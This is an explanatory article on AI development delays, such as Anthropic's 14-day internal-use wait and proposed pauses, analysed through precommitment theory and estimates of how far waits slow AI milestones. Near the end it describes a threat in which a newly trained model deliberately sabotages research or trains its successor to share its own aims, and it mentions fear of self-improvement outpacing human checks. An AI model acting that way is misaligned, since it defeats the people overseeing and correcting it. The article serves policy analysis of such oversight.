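# Waiting periods, staged releases and pauses as precommitments in AI development

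## What are waiting periods, staged releases, pauses and precommitments?

Waiting periods, staged releases and pauses are three ways of delaying the training, internal use or public release of an advanced AI model. Some AI companies have adopted such delays voluntarily, and researchers and campaigners have called for others, some of them compulsory. Supporters often defend a delay as a precommitment, a choice made now to remove a later option or make it less attractive, because the people choosing expect to choose badly later. For example, a company that expects to be rushing to match a rival next spring can decide this autumn how long it will test its next model. Critics reply that a delay may also bind people who never agreed to it.

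On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a delay of this sort. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The worry behind the rule is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build the next ones, perhaps faster than people can check them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a law requiring frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

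Very little outside Anthropic binds it to wait even the 14 days. The rule is voluntary and experimental, according to Revista E&N's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, and once the company judges internal use of the new model safe, staff may spend the two weeks on safety tests and on alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. Somebody at Anthropic therefore has to decide which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei names nobody who will check the 14 days or log which jobs involved the model. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, have worked inside the company, but their access is at the company's discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a contract, statute or regulator that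 would penalise Anthropic for ending the wait early, though its next announcement would lose some credibility if anyone found out.

### Where in a model's life a delay can act

A model's life has roughly seven stages, though they overlap. Pretraining comes first and is usually the most expensive. In it, the model learns from a very large body of data. In later training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and to succeed at tasks such as programming. Testing should run alongside the other stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares safety policies that provide for testing during training, before deployment and afterwards. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often for code and experiments for its successor. A limited release gives access to chosen customers or testers, and a general release opens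 the model to the public. Some developers also release the weights, the learned numbers that the model's output depends on, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

People have proposed or imposed delays at nearly all of these points. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The signatories of a 2023 open letter wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Indian Express, which also mentions the letter, reports that OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks in 2026. Developers can also hold back a finished model for more testing. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic had trained its first Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose to keep testing it internally instead of launching it, and that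 OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

The 14-day rule applies at internal deployment. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, though Tech Trenches notes that two new versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out only three weeks before the announcement. A staged release covers the period between limited and general release, when unauthorised people may still gain access. One unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced it and called it too dangerous for the public. Release of the weights is the last point at which a delay can help, because no developer can recall the copies.

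A delay at one stage does not hold up the earlier stages. A company can keep a model from its customers for six months and meanwhile use it to build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer holds before public release as a slowdown, because they do not reduce the speed at which capabilities grow. A delay in pretraining holds up every later stage for that model, but staff can still improve the models they already have.

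### Three kinds of delay, and some near relations

A waiting period is a fixed length of time that must pass before anyone may use a model for a stated purpose. A staged release gives access in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions each time. A pause halts training or release until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. Anthropic's 14 days are a waiting period. Its postponement of pretraining is a pause with both a date and a condition, because the company will start in January only if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

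Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Waiting periods and limits on computing power are two ways to pace development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a version with no halt. A government would specify the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. Beyond that point, it would give companies reasons to move staff and computers from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

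A "pause" can mean a halt to AI development itself or a halt to one company's releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also reports that his company has paused general releases. These statements are consistent because they refer to different kinds of pause. To understand a headline about a "pause", a reader needs to know what has stopped and for whom.

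Unlike a permanent ban, a pause has an end built into it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years while they build safeguards. The journalist Albergotti, in *View*, likens this plan to a fairy tale because it depends on trusting world leaders. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi, reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, called in November 2026 for a pause that would last until alignment and security are in a much better state. Nobody can say when Christiano's pause would end, and it would work as a ban if nobody could ever show that its condition had been met.

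Ordinary product delays are harder to separate out, because every software company ships late. Anthropic has some evidence that its six-week delay is more than slippage. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company is moving over 100 technical employees to safety, security and related work, and Amodei credits the delay with helping staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. The blogger at Tech Trenches answers that nobody outside saw the original November date, but also found the delay already disclosed as a risk to investors in the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so it is reasonable to believe that the company moved something. Outsiders cannot tell how much it moved, or whether it would have been ready in November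 anyway.

The main steps up to Anthropic's announcement were these:

- 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, as too dangerous.
- March 2023: the open letter's signatories ask for a six-month pause in training.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops that policy's central pledge to hold back.
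- August 2026: OpenAI discloses its two-week interruption of training.
- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to pace the frontier.
- November 2026: Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait.

### Forecast, plan, promise, precommitment

A safety framework, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, is a developer's public policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Such frameworks and announcements contain several kinds of statement about the future, which can be sorted by what happens to a developer that breaks them.

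Someone whose forecast fails was wrong but has not broken a commitment. Amodei's remark that AI may soon be able to build its successor without human help is a forecast. A plan is something its maker may change, owing at most an explanation. The January start of pretraining is a plan, and Amodei has already said that he may postpone it again. A promise invites other people to rely on it, so breaking it damages trust. With a precommitment, the maker either cannot do the forbidden thing or faces a consequence it cannot waive, such as a fine or a dispute with an outsider who holds one of the keys. The rule, contract, law or arrangement that creates the consequence is the commitment device. A statutory wait of 60 to 90 days would be a precommitment for a company that had asked for it, but only a restriction for a rival that had opposed it.

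There is no sharp line between promises and precommitments, because losing trust is a penalty too. A company that depends on its reputation might bind itself with a public promise alone, provided that outsiders would notice a breach and care about it. Anthropic's framework gives some idea of how well such promises bind. In 2023 the company promised to define the safeguards level called ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, it had defined the ASL-4 capability thresholds but not the detailed warning-sign tests, and a spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The third version of the framework also dropped the commitment not to go ahead where that would be dangerous. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for admitting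 this in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made later coordination harder. Nine months later, Anthropic still raised $81 billion from investors in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

There is a reasonable case for rules that their makers can revise. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software firm releases to learn from its faults. He argues that research on the risks could take decades to mature, and that companies do better to try something now and correct it than to wait for a polished rule. A framework that nobody could change would preserve the errors of its first draft. This seems right, but a company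 that keeps the power to revise its rules has made a plan, or at best a promise that it warns may change, and cannot also claim to have bound itself.

Anthropic's 14-day rule is one of the promises that come with a warning. Amodei calls it an experiment, says the period may grow, and describes the company's voluntary steps in general as ones he hopes "to formalize over time". He also concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could discourage a breach by making it visible. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to such evaluators. Zvi judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

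### How a delay starts and ends

A delay's trigger condition is the event or test result that starts it, and its exit condition is the date, event or decision that ends it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which follows Bloomberg's reporting, describes an example from February 2025. Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might use the model to make biological weapons. This warning was the trigger. Amodei ordered more tests, although rivals were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared. This result was the exit, and Anthropic released the model slightly late. The delay held under commercial pressure, but only for a few days.

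Many safety frameworks write the same sequence down in advance. METR finds two such provisions in them, one for halting deployment and one for halting development. Both apply when a dangerous capability appears before the developer has safeguards to match, and the halt ends when those safeguards are in place. Anthropic's waiting period, by contrast, starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier and ends 14 days later. Anyone who knows the starting date can check when the period ends, but it ends even if the testers have found something alarming. Making the end of a delay depend on safety follows the delay's purpose more closely, but someone has to judge whether the safety condition has been met. For the postponed pretraining, Anthropic itself makes that judgment.

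A conditional commitment depends on what others do as well as on the maker's own model. In June 2026 Anthropic urged AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors, Scientific American reported. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge as one that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. The 14-day rule is unconditional in this respect, because it applies whatever OpenAI or the Chinese laboratories do. A conditional commitment protects its maker from losing ground but has no effect until the others act. An unconditional commitment takes effect at once, but only its maker is held back, which is a reason to expect it to be small. The waiting periods fit this pattern, at 14 days for Anthropic alone and 60 to 90 days if the law makes its competitors wait too.

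Internal dissent over a delay comes from within the body that adopts it, such as from staff or board members, and external dissent comes from rivals, critics, the public or other states. A delay might suppress internal dissent because management has staked the company's reputation on it, so an employee who thinks it too short, too long or badly kept must contradict a public pledge, perhaps with evidence that the company treats as secret. It might suppress external dissent because leading developers can turn their own rule into a law that weaker rivals must obey, and can portray objectors as reckless. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to a company's advantage.

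## When does a rule bind its maker, and when does it bind somebody else?

Sacks's accusation reflects an old suspicion that talk of restraint can hide a restriction on others. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have argued about it for decades, mostly outside AI, and many of them start from the story of Ulysses and the Sirens in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and stops their ears with wax so that they can row past safely. His plan restricts the crew as well as himself.

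### Why a sensible person might want the ropes

Most people who make a plan expect to follow it unless something changes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a rational person may abandon a plan when nothing has changed except the date. He imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period. At each date τ, this person picks the path of consumption with the highest total value, where the total is

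∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt.

Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives at that date, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far t is from the present. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, its importance to him stays the same all year. But if its importance depends on how soon he will drink it, the weight will probably grow as September approaches, and a plan he made in spring may no longer look best in August.

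A person's plans are sure to stay consistent over time only if the weights follow λ(t) = k^t, where k is a constant, so that each further month of distance reduces the weight by the same proportion. With these weights, a person compares spending in 1957 with spending in 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957. People with any other pattern are liable to overturn their own plans, even if they forecast their tastes and means correctly. Strotz supposed that most people are born with weights that fall steeply at first and then level out, which would explain why so many resolve to start saving next month rather than now.

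Somebody who notices this about himself can plan only what he expects to carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Or he can precommit, as Strotz did in a small way by taking his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by being paid sooner.

### A company in January and in June

Suppose an AI company will have a new model ready in June. Waiting until September to release it would cost the company 10 in lost sales in June and save it 15 in September, because more testing would prevent expensive accidents. The company gives present costs and benefits full weight and all later ones a weight of 0.6. In January, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = +3, and the company plans to wait. In June, the cost is immediate, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1, and the company releases the model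 even though it has learned nothing new since January.

A penalty above 1, payable on release, makes the company keep to its plan. If the penalty were not due until September, it would have to exceed about 1.67, because the company would discount it too. In January the company should be willing to pay up to 3 for a reliable commitment device, because that is what the plan is worth to it.

Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. If the company instead discounted everything by a tenth for each month of delay, waiting would be worth about +0.55 in January and +0.94 in June, and the company would need no precommitment. If it discounted by a fifth each month, waiting would look bad on both dates, so it would never plan to wait. A company that asks for protection from its future self is therefore claiming that its preferences will reverse and that it should act on the earlier ones.

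Philosophers have questioned whether a rational agent needs a commitment device. Andreou suggests in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that paying to penalise or remove an option may be needlessly roundabout, because rational agents can resolve to do something and then do it. In the example, the company would only need to remember in June why it had decided to wait. This is a fair challenge for a single person of steady character, but it is weaker for a company, whose managers may leave between January and June and whose customers and regulators cannot inspect its resolve.

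Strotz had a different explanation for why people do not precommit more often. They are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. To add this uncertainty to the example, suppose tests in May show that waiting will bring a benefit of only 5. In June, waiting is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 10 = −7, and even the January planner would have chosen not to wait, because 5 is less than 10. With an unbreakable lock, the company would have to wait anyway. With a penalty of 2, it would pay the 2 and release. The ideal penalty here is 4, payable on release, because the company would then wait in June whenever the benefit exceeded 10 and release whenever it fell short, as it would have chosen in January. Nobody can set a real penalty so precisely, but the example shows that a stronger commitment is not always better.

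### Binding oneself to move somebody else

So far, the only person who needs restraining is the maker of the plan. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described people who bind themselves to get something from others. A house buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The bet restricts only the buyer, but the seller bears the cost, because once she learns of it she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

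Self-restriction can also help both sides. Schelling counted the right to be sued as an advantage, because nobody would lend money to someone no court could hold to a promise. In later essays on self-command, he turned to conflicts within one person. In one example, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it then. If she does, the doctor has to decide which request to obey, and Schelling did not think it should always be the earlier one.

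*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) calls a commitment reflexive if it restricts the person who makes it and transitive if it restricts someone else. Many are partly both. The conquistador Hernán Cortés sank his boats so that his expedition could not retreat. This was reflexive because he gave up his own way out, at some risk, although he wanted to fight on anyway. It was also transitive because it bound any soldier who would rather have sailed home and could not appeal the decision.

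Governments have a reason to bind themselves besides temptation and bargaining. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it will not build dams. But builders can work out that once houses stand on the plain, the government will find it best to protect them. They therefore build the houses, and the government then builds dams. Its aims never change and each decision is sensible at the time, yet it ends up worse off than a government with no power to build dams. Kydland and Prescott recommended policy rules that are hard to change quickly. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years.

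An AI developer could get into the same difficulty if customers expected it to give way. They would build their products around the launch date, whatever the developer had said about testing, and a delay would then harm them. A rule that customers believed in beforehand would prevent the problem.

The timing of a commitment may matter as much as its content. Strotz was willing to trust people to plan their spending for the rest of their lives, provided that the plan started a couple of years later. Sánchez-Cuenca reports the political scientist Adam Przeworski's objection that Ulysses bound himself before he heard the Sirens, whereas governments usually bind themselves when they are already tempted. A government facing angry miners, for example, may commit itself to keep paying subsidies that it ought to resist. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the objection goes too far, because people can learn from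 past temptation. A king who seized money in earlier wars may bind himself in peacetime not to do so in the next one. Frontier developers are already under commercial pressure, so their rules need to be more like the king's commitment, which guards against a known temptation, than the government's, which gives in to one.

### Delay as a commitment device

The philosopher Jon Elster made the Ulysses story central to this literature with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For him, binding oneself means doing something now that makes a later choice more likely by setting up a process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not qualify. Elster's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to a later book on the subject separates the reasons for precommitment from the devices used to achieve it. Anger can be either, since people take steps to avoid acting in anger and also work themselves into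 anger to get their way.

Elster's devices include discarding options, attaching penalties or rewards to them, avoiding information and imposing a delay. *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of the later book, begins with why these devices are odd, which is that most people would rather have more options than fewer, and rewards sooner rather than later. Seneca gives an old example of avoiding information in *On Anger*. Julius Caesar found letters to his defeated enemy Pompey from men who had been hostile or neutral, and burned them so that he would not be tempted to take revenge.

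A delay is milder than most of these devices, because the person can still do the forbidden thing later. For the same reason, it works only if something changes in the meantime, such as a passion subsiding or new information arriving.

American handgun laws provide one of the larger tests of delay. Waiting periods delay the delivery of a handgun, typically by two to seven days after purchase. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in death rates in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between states and of nationwide trends. They also controlled for background checks and, in some versions, for income, poverty,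 alcohol consumption, age and other characteristics.

Gun homicides fell by about 17% in states that adopted waiting periods, or about 36 fewer deaths a year in an average state. Given the standard error, the true reduction could be roughly 5% to 28%. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched weapons.

A state that adopts a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so Luca and colleagues also examined a case where states had little choice. From February 1994 to November 1998, the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on states that had neither a waiting period nor an instant background check. This created new waiting periods in 19 states. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%, and in gun suicides it was 6%.

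The suicide result is fragile. When Luca and colleagues let each state follow its own long-run trend and added economic and demographic controls, the fall in gun suicides disappeared, and suicides by other means appeared to rise. The fall in gun homicides remained but shrank to about 12%. The effects were also smaller when small states counted as much as large ones. Some of the laws are permit systems, which screen buyers as well as delay purchases, but controlling separately for permits did not change the main result. No statistical control could capture every local change in policing or the drug trade.

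Other reviewers have reached mixed conclusions. The Community Guide's *Violence*, an earlier American review that is now inactive, found that the effects of waiting periods were inconsistent or not statistically significant. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. RAND (2026) reports that its last scheduled review drew on 207 studies, but that rigorous research is still lacking in many areas of gun policy.

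More recent work suggests that a delay is less effective where people can easily avoid it. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises a study by Arnold and Priestley, who used county death records from 1991 to 2019. Gun suicides fell by about 5% overall, and the effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A frontier AI developer's customers can avoid its delay without travelling, by switching to a rival.

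These findings make it plausible that a short delay can prevent some irreversible acts, but they are little help in deciding how long an AI company should wait. Anger often fades within days, while a rival's launch is still a threat after two weeks and may be a greater one. An AI waiting period probably has to work by giving people time to learn more. The handgun laws are also an odd test of precommitment, because legislators imposed the wait on all buyers, whether they were in a rage or had thought about the purchase for a year, and hardly any had asked for it.

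### When the objector has not lapsed

The person who has thought for a year has a counterpart in the January and June example. Suppose one faction in the company believes extra testing will prevent few accidents, and values the benefit of waiting at 5 instead of 15. Its members do not discount the future, so for them waiting is worth 5 − 10 = −5 in both January and June.

| Who is judging | Value of waiting in January | Value of waiting in June | What changed |
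|---|---|---|---|
| Company that weighs the future at 0.6 | +3 | −1 | Only the date |
| Faction that values the benefit at 5 | −5 | −5 | Nothing |
| Company that learns in May that the benefit is 5 | +3 | −7 | The evidence |

In June, all three want to release the model. Someone who heard only that month's argument could not tell whether each was acting on temptation, disagreement or new evidence. They would also need to know what each thought in January and has learned since. A lock protects the tempted company from a lapse, but it overrides a judgement that the faction's members held in January and still hold. They may be wrong, though nothing in Strotz's theory shows that they are.

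Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, based his criticism of constitutional precommitment on this sort of disagreement. Defenders of a bill of rights often compare the nation to Ulysses, because the people, while calm, forbid themselves to do what they might do in a panic. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron answers that citizens disagree in good faith about what rights require, both when they adopt the bill and afterwards. The bill then protects the view of the side that won the first vote from later votes. Its supporters describe this as the people restraining themselves, but it may be one party restraining another.

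Waldron imagines a woman, Bridget, who is torn between faith and doubt. She decides for faith, locks up her library of theology and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. A few months later her doubts revive and she asks for the key. A friend who keeps a drunk man's car keys is upholding his real judgement, but Bridget's friend can't claim to be doing the same, because Bridget is thinking at least as clearly now as when she locked the library. By refusing her, the friend would be taking one side in an argument she is still having with herself.

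His other objection is that a constitutional court, unlike a rope, has to exercise judgment. It must decide what words such as "cruel" or "equal" require, and its judges disagree about this much as citizens do. People who hand such questions to a court are asking others to judge for them rather than binding themselves. The same is true of any pause that ends only when a model is "safe", because someone has to decide what "safe" requires.

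Waldron's argument is easy to stretch too far. Every law overrides somebody's judgement, and a majority that votes for a delay after a fair debate does the minority no special wrong. A rule that is hard to repeal needs more defence than an ordinary law because it stays in force after the majority has changed its mind. Sánchez-Cuenca shows why such rules are hard to avoid. Nobody will rely on a rule that a simple majority can both pass and repeal. In 1985 the American Congress passed a law to balance the budget by 1991, but it repealed the law in 1990, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion. A rule that needs a simple majority to pass but two-thirds to change is far more credible, but it also allows 51% of voters to bind a later 60%.

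An entrenched rule might not restrict the government that writes it. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a devout government that puts a ban on Sunday trading into the constitution. The government keeps no shops, so it has restricted shopkeepers and its own successors, and given up only the power to lift a ban it likes. A government that amends the constitution to forbid subsidies to state-owned firms, knowing that it will want to pay them, has bound itself in Strotz's sense. Legislators do not train AI models, so for them a compulsory waiting period is closer to the Sunday ban.

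Elster came to doubt that constitutions are self-binding. His preface credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster calls the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He also reminds readers that Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears as well as having himself tied to the mast. Constitutional theorists call this the binding-others problem. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, disputes it, arguing that whether a person is committed is often outside that person's control. That may be true of commitment in general, but it does little to answer someone who objects that nobody asked her.

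### Rules that make argument possible

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, defended binding rules a decade before Waldron's book. The epigraph of his *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* is Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes replies that many inherited rules make self-government possible, much as the rules of chess make it possible to play chess. Without rules on who may vote, when elections take place and how a bill becomes law, there is no majority to restrain. A generation that had to settle these rules again before each decision would have little time left to decide anything else.

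The argument is strongest for rules that protect critics. A majority that cannot jail its opponents or cancel the next election has less power, but it can still find out that it was wrong. Its members may also be glad of the protection when they are in the minority.

Waldron can accept much of this, because a debate needs some rules before it can begin. The dispute is over how many other rules that argument can justify. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes commitments that make democracy work, which he finds easy to justify, from those, such as a constitutional ban on budget deficits, that use democratic institutions to rule out particular outcomes. The distinction is sound, though some rules do both. Requiring a developer to wait 14 days while staff and outside assessors examine a model and argue about it would serve Holmes's purpose. A ban on ever revising the definition of a dangerous model would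 protect one side's answer to a question that researchers have not settled.

### Many people under one name

The example has treated the company as a single planner whose preferences shift. Elster warns that it can be very misleading to apply ideas about individuals to groups as if a group were one large individual. Strotz found this difficulty even within one person, whom he described as "an infinity of individuals" over time. He compared this person to a family of brothers in which the eldest surviving brother controls the estate and one brother dies each year. The brother in control may put the money in an irrevocable trust, or benefit his favourites now because he knows that his successor will not. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide whose wishes should prevail.

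A company is made up of people who really are separate and who hold different views at the same time. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 70 value the benefit of waiting at 15 and 30 value it at 5. The average is 12 and the cost is 10, so, leaving discounting aside, the company as a whole gains 2 by waiting. Its chief executive can truthfully say that the company has bound itself, but each of the 30 would say that colleagues had bound them to a wait with a net value of −5. If 30 of the majority then leave and their replacements agree with the minority, the average falls to 9, which is below the cost, and the commitment now binds most of the staff to the opinion of people who have left.

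States have the same problem, though official histories tend to play it down. In 1930 the American Congress passed the notoriously damaging Smoot-Hawley tariff. In 1934 it gave the president power to negotiate lower tariffs, and scholars have described this as Congress protecting itself from the lobbyists who had led it to pass the earlier act. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that Democrats outvoted Republicans, by 274 to 111 in the House and 57 to 33 in the Senate, to give this power to a Democratic president. He agrees that the arrangement helped Congress do what it could not do by itself, so the scholars' description is partly true. The Republicans also had some protection, because the president could cut no tariff by more than half and his authority lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

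It makes more sense to treat a group's self-binding as a matter of degree than as all or nothing. However large the vote for a delay, somebody inside will have opposed it or joined too late to be asked, and if that ruled out self-binding, no company or state could ever bind itself. A delay is closer to self-binding when the people who adopt it bear most of the burden, and when those who disagree had a say and can reopen the question.

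Because a company is made up of many people, it can also use some of them to bind itself. Ulysses needed a crew to tie the knots and ignore his orders. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster's later book, quotes Spinoza on kings who followed Ulysses' example by instructing their judges to apply the law even against the king. A company can likewise give its board, its safety staff or an outside evaluator the power to refuse a release. Sánchez-Cuenca points out the drawback of such an arrangement. A company that keeps full control over these people will order them to give way when it is tempted, but if it gives them real independence, they can use their power for purposes of their own.

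The short forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* raises the question of what would have happened if Ulysses had wanted to sail back to the Sirens after he was untied, and had found a new crew of ignorant sailors when the old one refused. A chief executive who can dismiss the people with the power to refuse has the option of replacing them from the start.

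## What would a waiting period change, and by how much?

A waiting period can delay either of two uses of a new model. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law delay the model's use in research on its successor. A government review before release delays its use by the public. A company can observe either wait without the other.

### Where the wait acts

Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes the people needed to build a frontier model: data scientists who work on theory, coders who implement it, engineers who scale up small prototypes, people who find or generate training data, and teams who check the result for safety. AI models do some of these jobs much better than others. Human coders may soon not need to write code themselves, but it could be some time before a model can negotiate for a collection of undigitised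 scientific papers.

The feedback loop starts when staff use the current model to write code, run experiments and prepare data. They find better training methods, which the company uses to train a new model. Once staff switch to the new model, they finish the next round of experiments faster. A waiting period delays only this switch. Research continues with the old model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided.

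The loss is easy to work out in a simple case. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Suppose, then, that the company does research at twice the unaided speed, and that its next model would raise this to three times. In a 14-day wait it does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of 42. At the new speed it needs just under five days to make up the missing 14. In general, a wait of w days costs

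w × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

days of progress. A new model that did not speed up research would cost nothing to hold back, and a single wait can never cost more than its own length.

The losses accumulate over several models. If three models in a row each make research 50% faster, the three waits add up to a loss of 14 days. If improvements arrive as a stream of small updates, each of which has to wait, the total loss is close to w × ln(R), where R is the overall factor by which research speeds up. The loss then equals one waiting period when research has become about 2.7 times as fast, and two when it has become about 7.4 times as fast. This arithmetic assumes that research speed depends only on the model in use. It also assumes that speed changes little during any one wait, so it is more reliable for a 14-day wait than for a 90-day one.

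### How much later the milestones would come

The AI Futures Project has made its own estimates with a much more elaborate model. Lifland (2026) published them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay. The estimates are for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is as good at AI research as the best people, so a company could fully automate its AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate nearly all white-collar work.

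| Delay | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives later by | Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Takeoff here means the period in which AI research speeds up sharply because AI does more and more of it. In both rows, the first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of one waiting period and the second by nearly two. The simple formula would give similar results if research became about three times as fast and then about seven times as fast, though Lifland's model doesn't necessarily include those speeds.

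The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule is in force in January 2027, a month after Amodei proposed it, and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could easily be much shorter or longer. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. If Anthropic alone waited, a rival might reach the milestones first, and the world would gain less time than Anthropic lost.

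How much a wait achieves depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, and people disagree about how strong that feedback loop is. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If he is right, each new model speeds up research only modestly, and a developer loses little by holding it back. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a rule against using the newest models in AI research has its largest effect if takeoff is fast, and therefore more dangerous, so people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose the rule. This is a good argument, although the doubters would still have to pay for auditors and accept that their staff would use second-best tools.

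Whether five months is a lot depends on what the time is for. Lifland thinks reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and recommends a longer wait than Amodei does. Amodei's case for the 14 days depends less on how much they delay progress. He argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation at once. A newly trained model might have undetected faults, and might build them into its successor if staff put it straight to work on one. The AI Futures Project considers a worse possibility, in which a model deliberately sabotages the research or trains its successor to share its own aims. Two weeks of testing could catch some of these problems even if the milestones hardly moved. But if Anthropic already spends ten days on checks before staff may use a new model, the rule adds only four days.

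### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is three times as long as the 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

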